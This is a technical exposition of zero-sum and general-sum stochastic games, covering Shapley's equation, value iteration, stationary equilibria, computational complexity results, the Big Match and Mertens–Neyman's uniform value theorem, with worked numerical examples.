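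The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-satisfiability, into a decision process. The puzzle is to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause, such as "x or y or not z", contains at least one true item. Tsitsiklis builds a process with two hubs, a and b, and two states for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false". From each variable state, the decision-maker chooses whether to go to a or to b. From either hub, the process can move at random to any variable, and the decision-maker then picks its "true" or "false" state. To keep the hubs in separate recurrent classes, one of the two states must lead back to a and the other to b. The states that lead to a therefore assign a value to every variable. From a, the process can also move at random to any clause, where the decision-maker must pick an item that leads back to a, which means a true one. Two recurrent classes are therefore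 possible exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Deciding whether a process is unichain is hard in general, but *On polynomial cases of the unichain classification problem for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives efficient algorithms for processes with a state that is recurrent under all pure stationary strategies, or a state that some action makes absorbing. If we run the deletion method with such a state as the target, the process is unichain exactly when no states are left. In the stock game, the state Good has both properties.

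Tsitsiklis also argues that the unichain condition is often the wrong one to test. A weaker condition, weak accessibility, is enough for a single decision-maker to be able to do equally well from every starting state. It requires that some strategy leads from any state to any other, ignoring states that play eventually leaves for good under every strategy. An ordinary graph search can check this.

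With two opposed players this is no longer enough, because one of them can prevent a change of state. Suppose player 2 pays player 1 one unit per round in the state High and nothing in Low, and that play changes state only when both players choose to move. Each state is accessible from the other, but player 1 will refuse to leave High and player 2 will refuse to leave Low. The game is therefore worth 1 if it starts in High and 0 if it starts in Low.

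## Solving discounted games with stationary strategies

A discounted game has a solution however many recurrent classes its chains have, because the distant future carries almost no weight. Irreducibility and the unichain condition matter when payoffs are long-run averages. In a two-player zero-sum discounted game, a single equation determines the value from every starting state and yields optimal stationary strategies.

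### Shapley's equation

Suppose an analyst already knew the value v(s′) of the game from every possible next state s′. The current round would then be an ordinary one-round game. If the players chose a and b in state s, player 1 would expect

(1−β) r(s, a, b) + β Σ q(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′).

Writing down this number for every pair of actions gives one matrix for each state. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, every finite matrix game has a value, written val, and each player has an optimal mixed action, meaning a probability distribution over actions that secures it. The values of the stochastic game should therefore satisfy Shapley's equation in every state s:

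v(s) = val over a, b of [(1−β) r(s, a, b) + β Σ q(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′)].

Because v appears on both sides of the equation, we need to prove that a solution exists and is unique. Let v be a list of guesses, one for each state, and let T(v) be the list of numbers that the right-hand side produces from v. A solution is a list that T leaves unchanged. We define the distance between two lists as their largest difference in any state.

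Changing each entry of a payoff matrix by at most c changes the game's value by at most c. Player 1's old optimal mixed action still secures at least the old value minus c, and Player 2's still holds Player 1 to at most the old value plus c.

Now take two lists v and w at distance d. The averages Σ q v and Σ q w differ by at most d, because the probabilities q sum to 1. Each matrix entry therefore differs by at most βd, and so does the value of each matrix. Hence

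distance(T(v), T(w)) ≤ β × distance(v, w).

If v and w were both solutions, this would give d ≤ βd. Since β is below 1, d must be 0, so there is at most one solution. Value iteration finds a solution by applying T repeatedly, starting from any list. Each step is at most β times as long as the one before, so the lists converge, and their limit solves the equation.

It remains to show that the solution v really is the value of the game. Let player 1 use, in each state, an optimal mixed action for that state's matrix. Whatever player 2 does, and whatever happened earlier, the expected value of (1−β)r_t + βv(s_{t+1}) is then at least v(s_t) in every round t, where r_t is the payoff in that round. Multiply this inequality by β^(t−1) and add up the first n rounds. Most of the terms in v cancel, leaving

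(1−β) E[r₁ + βr₂ + … + β^(n−1)r_n] + βⁿ E[v(s_{n+1})] ≥ v(s₁).

The last term on the left vanishes as n grows, so player 1 secures at least v(s₁) against every strategy, including those that react to the whole history. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that player 2 can keep player 1's payoff to at most v(s₁). Both strategies depend only on the current state, so both players have optimal strategies that are stationary.

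### A game with an irrational value

Consider a game with a live state and a dead state. In the live state, player 1 chooses the top or bottom row and player 2 chooses the left or right column. Player 2 pays 4 to player 1 for top-left, 2 for bottom-right, and 0 otherwise. Top-left and bottom-right count as matches, and play continues in the live state after a match. After a mismatch, play moves permanently to the dead state, where the payoff is always 0.

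Let β = 1/2, and let v be the value of the live state. The matrix is

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 + v/2 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 + v/2 |

If such a matrix has positive entries a and b on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, player 1's optimal probability of playing the top row is b/(a + b), which makes both columns equally costly for player 2. The value is ab/(a + b), so

v = (2 + v/2)(1 + v/2) / (3 + v).

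This simplifies to 3v² + 6v − 8 = 0. The positive root is v = √33/3 − 1 ≈ 0.915, and player 1 plays the top row with probability (√33 − 5)/2 ≈ 0.372. By symmetry, player 2 plays the left column with the same probability.

Value iteration starting from 0 gives the following results:

| Rounds left | Value | Distance from the limit | Probability of the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.248 | 0.333 |
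| 2 | 0.848 | 0.066 | 0.364 |
| 3 | 0.897 | 0.018 | 0.370 |
| 4 | 0.910 | 0.005 | 0.372 |
| No last round | 0.915 | 0 | 0.372 |

Each row before the last also solves a version of the game that stops after that number of rounds. Renault notes that players in a finite game have optimal Markov strategies, and here those strategies depend on the round number. With one round left, only the payoffs of 4 and 2 matter. In earlier rounds, continuing is worth the same after either match, which makes the two matches more alike and moves the probabilities closer to one half. When there is no last round, every visit to the live state is the same, so one probability is enough.

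Each step reduces the distance from the limit to about 27% of what it was, although the proof guarantees only a reduction to 50%. Under the optimal strategies, play continues after a round with probability 0.372² + 0.628² ≈ 0.533, so an error in the estimated future value matters only about half the time. Multiplying the guaranteed factor of 0.5 by 0.533 gives about 0.27.

The analyst does not know the limit and so needs a rule for when to stop iterating. Soleymani and Farina (2026) state a standard one in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. The distance from v to the solution is at most the distance from v to T(v), divided by 1−β. The step from 0.848 to 0.897 has length 0.0487, so 0.848 is within 0.0487/(1−β) = 0.0974 of the true value.

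The value contains √33 even though the payoffs, the transition probabilities and β are all rational. This can't happen with a single decision-maker. As Renault explains, a single player has an optimal pure stationary strategy, whose payoff is rational because it solves linear equations with rational coefficients. In the matching game, the optimal probabilities depend on v, so the equation for v is quadratic. A computer that works with fractions can therefore approximate the value to any precision but cannot represent it exactly.

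### Facing opponents who play stationary strategies

If player 2 commits to a stationary strategy y, player 1 is left with a Markov decision process. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, obtain its payoffs and transition probabilities by averaging over player 2's actions:

r_y(s, a) = Σ y(b | s) r(s, a, b)

q_y(s′ | s, a) = Σ y(b | s) q(s′ | s, a, b).

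With more players, the averages run over the actions of everyone else. Shapley's equation becomes the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of [(1−β) r_y(s, a) + β Σ q_y(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

The earlier proof still works with max in place of val. The equation has one solution, which is the most player 1 can earn against y, and player 1 can earn it with a pure stationary strategy. Remembering the past cannot help player 1, because the opponent's behaviour and the rules depend only on the current state.

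In the matching game, suppose player 1 ignores the future and plays the top row with probability 1/3 in every round. If player 2 always chooses left, player 1's payoff w satisfies w = (1/3)(2 + w/2), so w = 0.8. If player 2 always chooses right, w = (2/3)(1 + w/2), so w = 1. Player 2 therefore does best by always choosing left, and the short-sighted strategy guarantees player 1 only 0.8 instead of 0.915.

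To check whether a set of stationary strategies, one for each player, is an equilibrium, we first compute the payoffs V with the matrix formula for a fixed chain. Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, points out that the strategies are an equilibrium exactly when no player can gain by changing one action in one round and then returning to the original strategy. If no such change helps a player, V already satisfies that player's Bellman equation, whose only solution is the best attainable payoff. With 20 states and two actions in each, this check takes at most 40 comparisons per player, so we don't need to list all the pure strategies.

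In the shared-stock game, let β = 0.9 and let both users take heavy catches in every round. Each user's payoff is then 2.375 from Good and 2.0625 from Bad, a difference of 0.3125. On the scale of one round, a user who takes a single light catch in Good loses 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 from the smaller catch. The light catch also raises the chance that the stock stays Good from 0.6 to 1, which adds 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3125 = 0.1125 to the user's payoff. The net gain is 0.0125, so heavy fishing by both users is not an equilibrium.

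Levy also gives a bound for approximate equilibria. If no one-round change gains more than ε, no strategy of any kind gains more than ε/(1−β). For the stock, the bound is 0.0125/0.1 = 0.125. A user who always takes light catches in Good reaches this bound, because the stock then never declines and the payoff from Good rises from 2.375 to 2.5.

All of this requires the other players to keep their strategies fixed. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, separates exact reductions from analogies that fail under identifiable conditions. An analogy fails, for example, when several players learn at once, because each player's changing behaviour alters the decision problem the others face.

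### Many players and general payoffs

When payoffs do not sum to zero, the one-round game in a state can have several Nash equilibria with different payoffs. No single number can then replace val, and the proof by shrinking distances fails. For example, the stock game at β = 0.9 has several stationary equilibria. In one, both users take a heavy catch with probability 7/9 in Good and always take heavy catches in Bad, and each gets 2.5 starting from Good. In another, the first user always takes heavy catches, while the second takes light ones in Good and heavy ones in Bad. Starting from Good, the first user then gets 3.5 and the second gets 2.5. The one-round test confirms both equilibria but does not determine which one the users will play.

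Every discounted game with finitely many players, states and actions has at least one stationary equilibrium. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, and Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, established this in the same volume of a Hiroshima University journal. Fink's motivating example was a group of firms that compete for a market and periodically revise their strategies.

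The existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem, such as Kakutani's. It considers the set of all lists of stationary strategies, one for each player. This set is closed and bounded, and it is also convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. For each list x, B(x) is the set of all lists in which every player uses a stationary best reply to the others' strategies in x. A list x is an equilibrium if it belongs to B(x). Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a list exists if B(x) is always nonempty and convex, and if limits of best replies are still best replies, so that whenever x converges to x* and a list y in B(x) converges to y*, y* belongs to B(x*).

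All three properties follow from the Markov decision process. It always has an optimal stationary strategy, so B(x) is not empty. A stationary strategy is optimal exactly when, in every state, it uses only actions that attain the maximum in the Bellman equation. Any mixture of two such strategies also uses only those actions, so B(x) is convex. Discounted payoffs change continuously with the strategies, so if the opponents' strategies and a sequence of best replies to them both converge, the limiting reply is optimal against the limiting strategies. This last step can fail with long-run average payoffs, because an arbitrarily small transition probability can connect two recurrent classes.

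Unlike Shapley's proof, this one gives no procedure guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, and it does not rule out other equilibria in which players' actions depend on earlier play.

### Games with infinitely many states

Economic models often use a continuous state, such as an exact quantity of fish or capital. The existence result extends to countably many states, which can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but in general it fails for a continuous state.

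The finite-state proof fails because strategies can vary ever more rapidly from state to state. Suppose two players both choose L in some states and R in the others, and take a sequence of such strategies in which the L and R states alternate in ever finer stripes. In the natural limit, each player mixes half and half in every state. Their choices no longer always match, so their payoffs may jump.

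Levy's first example shows that the problem can occur. In each round, one player chooses L or R. The state records whose turn it is and an endless sequence of signs, each +1 or −1. If the first sign is +1, the player wants to match the next player's choice, and if it is −1, to do the opposite. Unless the game ends, the first sign then drops off the sequence and the turn passes to the next player. The players move in a cycle long enough that payoffs from a player's next turn hardly matter.

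A simplified version without mixing shows the difficulty. Let f(y) be +1 if the player chooses L after the sequence y = (y₀, y₁, y₂, …), and −1 if the player chooses R. Equilibrium requires

f(y₀, y₁, y₂, …) = y₀ f(y₁, y₂, …) = y₀y₁ f(y₂, y₃, …),

and so on. Flipping any one sign, however far along, reverses the player's action. If the signs are tosses of a fair coin, a rule that looks at only the first thousand of them will agree with f exactly half the time. Expected payoffs are only well defined for measurable strategies, and every measurable strategy can be approximated by rules that look at finitely many signs. So no measurable strategy has the required property. Levy's full game allows mixing, but its payoffs ensure that, of the two states that can precede a given state, at least one has a player who is not indifferent.

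This game has no stationary equilibria, even approximate ones, once the permitted gain from deviating is small enough, and small changes to the payoffs, the transition probabilities or the discount factor do not create any. Replacing the continuum with a finite grid gives a game that does have a stationary equilibrium, by Fink's theorem. But however fine the grid, if the players used that equilibrium in the original game, some player would still have a sizeable gain from deviating.

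The transitions in this example are deterministic, but many economic models assume some noise. Under a common assumption called absolute continuity, the current state and actions can change the relative likelihood of next states, but they cannot give positive probability to a set of states that has probability zero under one fixed distribution. Approximate stationary equilibria exist under this assumption. Levy's second example was meant to show that exact ones may not, but McLennan found an error in it. Levy and McLennan (2014) explain the error in a corrigendum and give a new example by Levy that proves the same conclusion.

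He and Sun (2017), in *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, found a condition under which exact stationary equilibria exist. In its simplest form, the previous round influences only a coarse description of the next state, and the rest is fresh random variation, such as a demand shock. The general condition allows a sum of finitely many terms of this kind. The distribution of a shock can therefore depend on discrete events in the previous round, such as whether a firm entered the market.

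The random variation helps because fixed-point arguments based on continuation values require convex sets of payoffs. Two equilibria of a one-round game might give payoffs of (3, 1) and (1, 3), while no equilibrium gives the average, (2, 2). Players could achieve that average in expectation by using a public coin toss to choose between the two equilibria. Under He and Sun's condition, the shock can replace the coin toss. Players use one equilibrium for some values of the shock and the other for the rest, and only the average payoff over these values matters in the previous round.

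### How hard the computation is

Proving that a solution exists does not show how hard it is to compute. Computer scientists measure difficulty by how an algorithm's running time grows with the length L of the input, which here includes the digits of every payoff and probability and of β. A polynomial-time algorithm takes at most a fixed power of L steps. A quasipolynomial one takes longer, for example 2 to the power (log₂ L)² steps. At L = 1,000 that is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10⁹ for L³ and 10³⁰¹ for 2 to the power L.

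With general payoffs, finding a stationary equilibrium is hard even in a repeated game with one state. Such an equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, and finding one is PPAD-complete even with two players. PPAD is a class of search problems that are guaranteed to have a solution. In a typical example, one end of a path through an enormous network is given, and the task is to find another end. The path must end somewhere, but following it could take exponentially many steps, and no one has found a polynomial-time method for the hardest problems in the class.

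*On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* proves that finding an approximate equilibrium in stationary strategies is PPAD-complete for discounted games with finitely many states, so adding states does not move the problem beyond PPAD. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved in 2022 that the approximate problem remains PPAD-hard for two players who never move simultaneously, even with a fixed discount factor.

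Zero-sum games are easier because Shapley's equation has only one solution. Each step of value iteration solves one matrix game per state, which linear programming does in polynomial time. The number of steps grows in proportion to 1/(1−β), so the method is fast when β is fixed at, say, 0.9. But β = 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ can be written with only fifty binary digits, and value iteration may then need about 780 trillion steps to halve the error.

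Soleymani and Farina's algorithm, from October 2026, largely removes this dependence on β. For d states, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a permitted error of ε, it takes at most

(log(1/((1−β)ε)))^(C log² d)

steps, where C is a constant. This is quasipolynomial in the length of the input. The algorithm keeps a cube that contains the unknown list of values, with one dimension for each state. If the cube has side D, the value for each state is at least D/2 from one of the two opposite faces. Moving that face inwards by D/8 is therefore safe, and doing so in every dimension leaves a cube with sides 7/8 as long. The difficult part is finding out which face is safe to move. The algorithm solves related problems with at most half as many states and combines many weakly informative answers by majority vote. For games with simultaneous moves, it approximates the discounted values.

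Long-run average payoffs are harder to handle when players move simultaneously. The average value is the limit of discounted values as β rises to 1, but a good approximation may require a β so close to 1 that writing it down takes exponentially many digits, in which case the quasipolynomial bound is no longer useful. An algorithm also cannot always guess a good stationary strategy and check it, because near-optimal play in games such as the Big Match requires memory.

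Asadi and Chatterjee nevertheless prove that approximating the average value belongs to TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions are quick to check. The same holds for reachability payoffs, which are 1 if play ever reaches a target state and 0 otherwise, and for discounted payoffs with β extremely close to 1. These results do not give a polynomial-time algorithm.

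Deciding exactly whether a value reaches a given threshold is harder still. In the matching game, it is easy to check whether the value is at least 0.91, because this is equivalent to √33 being at least 5.73. Larger games can encode much more difficult comparisons. Asadi and Chatterjee show that, for average and reachability payoffs, the exact problem is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether an integer is positive given only a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications that produces it. Such a sequence can be short even when the integer is huge. Starting from 2 and squaring thirty times gives a number with more than 300 million digits.

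Games of perfect information are easier to solve because only one player has a choice in each state. Every matrix therefore has a single row or column, and val becomes a maximum or a minimum. Pure stationary strategies are optimal for discounted, average and reachability payoffs, and rational inputs give rational values. A sufficiently close approximation therefore identifies the exact answer, and Soleymani and Farina's method solves these games exactly in quasipolynomial time. Andersson and Miltersen proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of the three payoff criteria would yield one for the others.

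For decades no one knew whether such an algorithm existed. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) recount in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* that Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick found one for discounted games with fixed β, but their bound grows with 1/(1−β). Progress came quickly in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes quasipolynomial algorithms for average-payoff and related games. According to Lu and colleagues, the one for games with chance moves finds every state with a non-negative average value in 2 to the power O((log L)²) steps. The OpenAI algorithms use the fact that raising the value of a future state never lowers the value of the current one, a property Soleymani and Farina's algorithm does not need.

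Lu and colleagues then obtained polynomial bounds for two special cases. Their algorithm solves discounted games without chance moves in a number of arithmetic operations that does not depend on β. It also solves average-payoff games with k random positions in N^(O(2ᵏ)) operations, where N measures the size of the game, so the time is polynomial for any fixed k. The method removes random positions one at a time by replacing each with an ending that pays an unknown amount x and finding the x that equals the position's true value.

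The general case followed in the same month. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, reports a polynomial-time algorithm that finds optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. Asadi and Chatterjee, in their paper also from November, still describe whether such an algorithm exists as an open question.

In a discounted game with perfect information, a player who knows the values can find an optimal action by choosing one that attains the maximum or minimum in the Bellman equation. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, show that there is no such shortcut for long-run averages, even without chance moves. Suppose a player in state A can stay there for a payoff of 0 or move to state B, also for 0, and that B then pays 1 in every round. Both states have an average value of 1, so comparing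 their values does not distinguish staying from moving, but a player who stays in A for ever gets 0. With discounting, moving at once is worth β and waiting one round first is worth β², so the player can tell from the Bellman equation that moving is better.

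## Long-run average payoffs: when stationary strategies are enough

As the last example showed, waiting does not reduce a player's long-run average payoff unless it goes on forever, in which case the player loses the whole payoff. The average payoff cannot jump like this in a game that has one recurrent class whatever stationary strategies the players use. In such games, stationary strategies work as well for average payoffs as they do for discounted ones. In other games, a player may have to keep a record of past play.

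### Games with one recurrent class

When a chain has one recurrent class, each player's average payoff is Σ π(s) r(s) from every starting state. In the stock game, let a be the probability that a Good stock turns Bad and b the probability that a Bad stock recovers. Then π(G) = b/(a + b), and a user's average payoff is

(b r(G) + a r(B)) / (a + b).

All four quantities change continuously with the users' strategies. Since b is at least 0.2, the denominator is never zero, so the average payoff is also continuous. It would not be continuous if a and b could both be zero. A stock with a = b = 0.001 is Good half the time, and raising b to 0.003 makes it Good three quarters of the time, but with a = b = 0 the stock stays in its starting state forever.

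Discounted payoffs also stay close to the average. Weighting the discounted payoffs V(s) by π gives exactly the average payoff, because π(I − βP) = (1−β)π. The average therefore lies between the lowest and the highest V(s). In the stock game,

V(G) − V(B) = (1−β)(r(G) − r(B)) / (1 − β(1 − a − b)),

which is at most 15(1−β) for every pair of stationary strategies. At β = 0.999, a discounted payoff is never more than 0.015 away from the average.

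Because of this closeness, a limit of Fink's discounted equilibria is an equilibrium for average payoffs. Suppose the stationary equilibria converge to a list of strategies x* along some values of β rising to 1. If a player could gain 0.1 in average payoff by switching from x* to another stationary strategy, switching to that strategy would also raise their payoff in the discounted games with β close enough to 1, which contradicts their being in equilibrium. A player with stationary opponents faces a Markov decision process, so strategies that use the history gain nothing more, and x* is an equilibrium. Thuijsman, in *A Survey on Optimality and Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, describes a proof of this kind for irreducible and unichain games. Rogers (1969), Sobel (1971) and Federgruen (1978) had established the result for these games earlier. For zero-sum irreducible games, Neyman credits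 Hoffman and Karp (1966) with proving that a value and optimal stationary strategies exist.

### The average-payoff equation

In a zero-sum unichain game with β close to 1, the discounted value is approximately g + (1−β)h(s), where g is the average value and h(s) corrects for the starting state. Put this into Shapley's equation, subtract βg from both sides, divide by 1−β and let β rise to 1. The result is

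g + h(s) = val over a, b of [r(s, a, b) + Σ q(s′ | s, a, b) h(s′)].

The number h(s) is the relative value of state s. The difference h(s) − h(s′) is the extra total payoff, over the whole future, from starting in s instead of s′. Only differences matter, so we can set one relative value to zero.

Any solution gives player 1 an optimal stationary strategy, which is to play an optimal mixed action for the matrix in each state. The expected value of r_t + h(s_{t+1}) is then at least g + h(s_t) in every round. Adding up n rounds and cancelling the relative values shows that player 1's average over those rounds is at least

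g − (max h − min h)/n.

Player 2 can limit the average in the same way. Neither player needs to know n.

Consider a game with states High and Low. In High, player 2 pays 2 for top-left and 1 for bottom-right, and play then moves to Low. The other two combinations pay nothing and leave play in High. In Low nobody pays anything, and play returns to High with probability 1/2. Set h(Low) = 0 and h(High) = d. The equation for Low is g = d/2, and the equation for High is

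g + d = val of the matrix with rows (2, d) and (d, 1).

Solving the two together gives g = (9 − √17)/16 ≈ 0.305 and d ≈ 0.610, and player 1 chooses the top row with probability about 0.219. If player 1 considered only the current round, the probability would be 1/3 and player 1 could guarantee at most 2/7 ≈ 0.286.

For a single decision-maker, max replaces val. If the other user of the stock chooses actions by tossing a coin, h(G) − h(B) is the 5 extra units of catch gained by starting in Good. Every action then attains the maximum.

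If play can end up in separate recurrent classes with different average payoffs, no single g satisfies the equation. Some such zero-sum games still have optimal stationary strategies. Besides games of perfect information, Thuijsman lists games in which one player controls all the transitions.

### The Big Match

Gillette (1957) introduced a game, later named the Big Match, in which stationary strategies fail completely for one player. In every round player 1 chooses Stop or Continue, while player 2 chooses Left or Right. Player 2 pays player 1 as follows:

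| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 in this and every later round | 0 in this and every later round |
| Continue | 0 in this round | 1 in this round |

Player 2 can hold the average payoff to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin every round, since Stop and Continue then each have an expected payoff of 1/2.

Suppose player 1 stops with the same probability p in every round. If p is positive, player 2 can choose Right in every round. Play then eventually stops, and player 1 gets 0 from that point on. If p is zero, player 2 can choose Left in every round, and player 1 always gets 0. No stationary strategy therefore guarantees player 1 more than 0. Against a player 2 who always chooses Right, player 1's average payoff is 0 for every positive p and 1 for p = 0.

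Letting p vary with the round number does not help player 1. For any small ε, player 2 can work out in advance a round N after which the probability of a stop is below ε. Player 2 then chooses Right up to round N and Left afterwards. A stop by round N gives player 1 nothing from then on, and if play never stops, player 1 gets nothing after round N. The expected average is therefore at most ε.

With discounting, player 1 can secure 1/2. Let v be the value while play continues. If player 1 stops with probability p, the expected payoff is

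p + (1−p)βv against Left, and (1−p)(1−β + βv) against Right.

These are equal when p = (1−p)(1−β), so

p = (1−β)/(2−β).

Putting this p into either expression and setting it equal to v gives v = 1/2, for every β.

The optimal stopping probability is 1/11 at β = 0.9 and 1/101 at β = 0.99. As β rises to 1 it falls to 0, so the limit of the optimal strategies is never to stop, which guarantees nothing. Stopping at a small fixed rate is no better, because the rate has to match the discount factor. A player who stops with probability 1/101 can guarantee the following:

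| Payoff criterion | Guarantee | Player 2's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.9 | 0.091 | Always Left |
| β = 0.99 | 0.5 | Any |
| β = 0.999 | 0.091 | Always Right |
| Long-run average | 0 | Always Right |

At β = 0.9 the stop usually comes too late to raise the average much, and at β = 0.999 it comes so early that the zeros after it dominate the average. Knowing the number of rounds would also solve player 1's problem, because stopping with probability 1/(n + 1) when n rounds remain, including the current one, secures an average of 1/2.

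### Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy

In 1968 Blackwell and Ferguson showed that player 1 can get arbitrarily close to 1/2 without knowing the length of the game, by reacting to player 2's past choices. Renault gives a strategy of this type with a short proof. Let m be the number of times player 2 has chosen Right minus the number of times player 2 has chosen Left, and fix a whole number M. While play continues, player 1 stops with probability

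1/(m + M + 1)².

With M = 9, player 1 stops with probability 1/100 in the first round, 1/400 when Rights lead by ten, and for certain when Lefts lead by nine. Player 1 has little reason to risk stopping after many Rights, having earned 1 from each of them. After many Lefts, player 1 has earned little, but player 2 has repeatedly risked a stop on Left.

To prove that this works, score a game as 1/2 while play continues, 1 after a stop on Left and 0 after a stop on Right. Let w(M) = M/(2(M + 1)). The claim is that the expected score after any number of rounds is at least w(M). It holds at the start, when the score is 1/2. After a round without a stop, player 1 is in the position of someone starting afresh with M − 1 if player 2 chose Left, or M + 1 if player 2 chose Right. If the claim holds for one number of rounds, then for one round more the expected score is at least

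1/(M+1)² + (1 − 1/(M+1)²) w(M−1) = w(M) after Left,

(1 − 1/(M+1)²) w(M+1) = w(M) after Right.

The claim therefore holds for any number of rounds, whatever player 2 does. In addition, Lefts can never lead by more than M while play continues, so the payoffs before a stop average nearly 1/2. Combining the two facts, player 1's expected average over T rounds is at least

M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T).

A larger M gives a higher eventual guarantee, but the bound takes longer to become useful. For M = 9, the bound is 0.4455 after 1,000 rounds and approaches 0.45. For M = 99, it approaches 0.495 but is below zero until round 100.

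Against a player 2 who always chooses Right, the stopping probabilities with M = 9 are 1/100, 1/121, 1/144 and so on. They shrink so fast that player 1 has a 0.9 probability of never stopping, whereas with a fixed positive probability player 1 would be certain to stop eventually. Thuijsman describes a version in which the stopping probability is ε²(1−ε)ᵏ, where k is the number of Rights minus the number of Lefts so far, or zero if that difference is negative.

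The tally m has no upper limit, so adding it to the state gives a Markov chain with infinitely many states, as with HardMajority. Thuijsman cites a theorem of Flesch and colleagues that a player with an exactly optimal strategy for average payoffs also has stationary strategies that come arbitrarily close to optimal. Player 1 has no such stationary strategies in the Big Match, so no strategy guarantees player 1 exactly 1/2.

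### Mertens and Neyman's theorem

Players can do well in some games with absorbing states without keeping a record of past play. Everett (1957) studied recursive games, which pay nothing until play reaches an absorbing state, and showed that stationary strategies come arbitrarily close to optimal in them. In one of Renault's examples, play continues only after top-left. Top-right and bottom-left end it with a payoff of 1 for ever, and bottom-right ends it with 0 for ever. If player 1 chooses the bottom row with a small fixed probability p, play eventually ends with a payoff of 1 if player 2 keeps choosing Left, and ends immediately with an average payoff of 1 − p if player 2 chooses Right. The discounted value, 1/(1 + √(1−β)), rises slowly to 1 as β approaches 1, from about 0.909 at β = 0.99 to 0.990 at β = 0.9999.

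Bewley and Kohlberg (1976) proved that in every finite zero-sum game the discounted value for β near 1 is a power series in some root of 1−β. The value therefore has a limit as β approaches 1, and the values of long finite games have the same limit. But this does not show that one strategy works for all long games. Kohlberg (1974) had already proved that absorbing games, which have only one non-absorbing state, have an average value, and Mertens and Neyman (1981) proved the same for all finite zero-sum games.

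They proved that every zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions has a uniform value v. For every ε > 0, player 1 has a single strategy that earns an average of at least v − ε in every sufficiently long game, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 likewise has a single strategy that holds the average to at most v + ε. The theorem assumes that both players observe the state and all past actions; hidden states need a separate treatment.

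The strategy adjusts the discount factor β, or equivalently λ = 1−β, in response to past payoffs. Player 1 keeps a running total d that never falls below its starting level. After each round, player 1 adds the payoff just received and a small amount, 4ε, then subtracts the λ-discounted value of the state just reached. A fixed decreasing function converts d into a new λ, so player 1 becomes more patient after good payoffs and less patient after poor ones. Player 1 then plays the stationary strategy that is optimal for the new λ.

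In the Big Match, the discounted value is 1/2 for every β, and the account d can be converted to a discount rate by λ = 1/d². The account rises by about 1/2 after Right and falls by about 1/2 after Left, unless it is at its floor. Substituting for λ in the discounted optimum λ/(1 + λ) gives a stopping probability of 1/(d² + 1), which is again roughly inversely proportional to the square of a running tally.

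For the general proof, suppose that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The account absorbs the difference between payoffs and values, so player 1's average can fall well short of the value only if the account spends much of the game at its floor, where λ has its largest value, λ₁. Renault's version of the proof rules this out. Bewley and Kohlberg's series allows a choice of conversion for which one update of λ changes the value by at most ελ. Under the strategy, a slightly adjusted value of the current state then rises by at least 2ελ per round in expectation. Since the value cannot exceed 1, the expected total of λ over all rounds is at most 1/ε, and the expected number of rounds at the floor is at most 1/(ελ₁). This bound does not grow with the length of the game, so the effect of these rounds on the average shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. In every sufficiently long game, player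 1 gets at least v − 8ε.

Neyman's 2026 paper extends the result to players who are unsure of their own time preferences. It covers all weightings that never give a later round more weight than an earlier one. In a finite zero-sum game, player 1 can choose a nearly optimal strategy for each weighting so that a small change in the weights changes the strategy only slightly.

### General payoffs and Sorin's game

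When payoffs do not sum to zero, the usual aim is an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. The ε is necessary because some games, such as the Big Match, have no exact equilibrium. The Big Match is zero-sum, so an exact equilibrium would consist of optimal strategies, and one of the players has no optimal strategy.

Stationary ε-equilibria can fail to exist even when only one player has a choice in each state. In an example of Thuijsman's, player 1 can either end the game, with payoffs of 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, or gamble. With probability 1/2, the gamble ends the game with payoffs of 3 and −1. Otherwise, it passes the move to player 2, who can return it or keep it. Both players get 0 for as long as play continues.

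Suppose either player may move first. If player 2 returns the move with positive probability, player 1's best strategy is to keep gambling until the game ends with 3, but then player 2 would rather keep the move and get 0. If player 2 never returns the move, a gamble is worth only 1.5 to player 1, so player 1 takes the safe exit, and player 2 would then gain by returning the move. Player 2 can resolve this conflict with a threat, returning the move as long as player 1 has never gambled and keeping it forever otherwise. Player 1 then takes the safe exit.

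Sorin's game, from 1986, shows that even the payoffs of discounted equilibria can mislead. It has the same structure as the Big Match, with player 1's payoff listed first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | (0, 2) for ever | (1, 0) for ever |
| Continue | (1, 0) in this round | (0, 1) in this round |

In the stationary discounted equilibrium, player 2 chooses each action with probability 1/2 and player 1 stops with probability (1−β)/(3−β). The payoffs are (1/2, 2/3) for every β. Thuijsman reports that all discounted equilibria give this pair, so it is the limit as β rises to 1. But the payoffs of average-payoff equilibria lie on the line segment from (1/2, 1) to (2/3, 2/3), which does not contain (1/2, 2/3).

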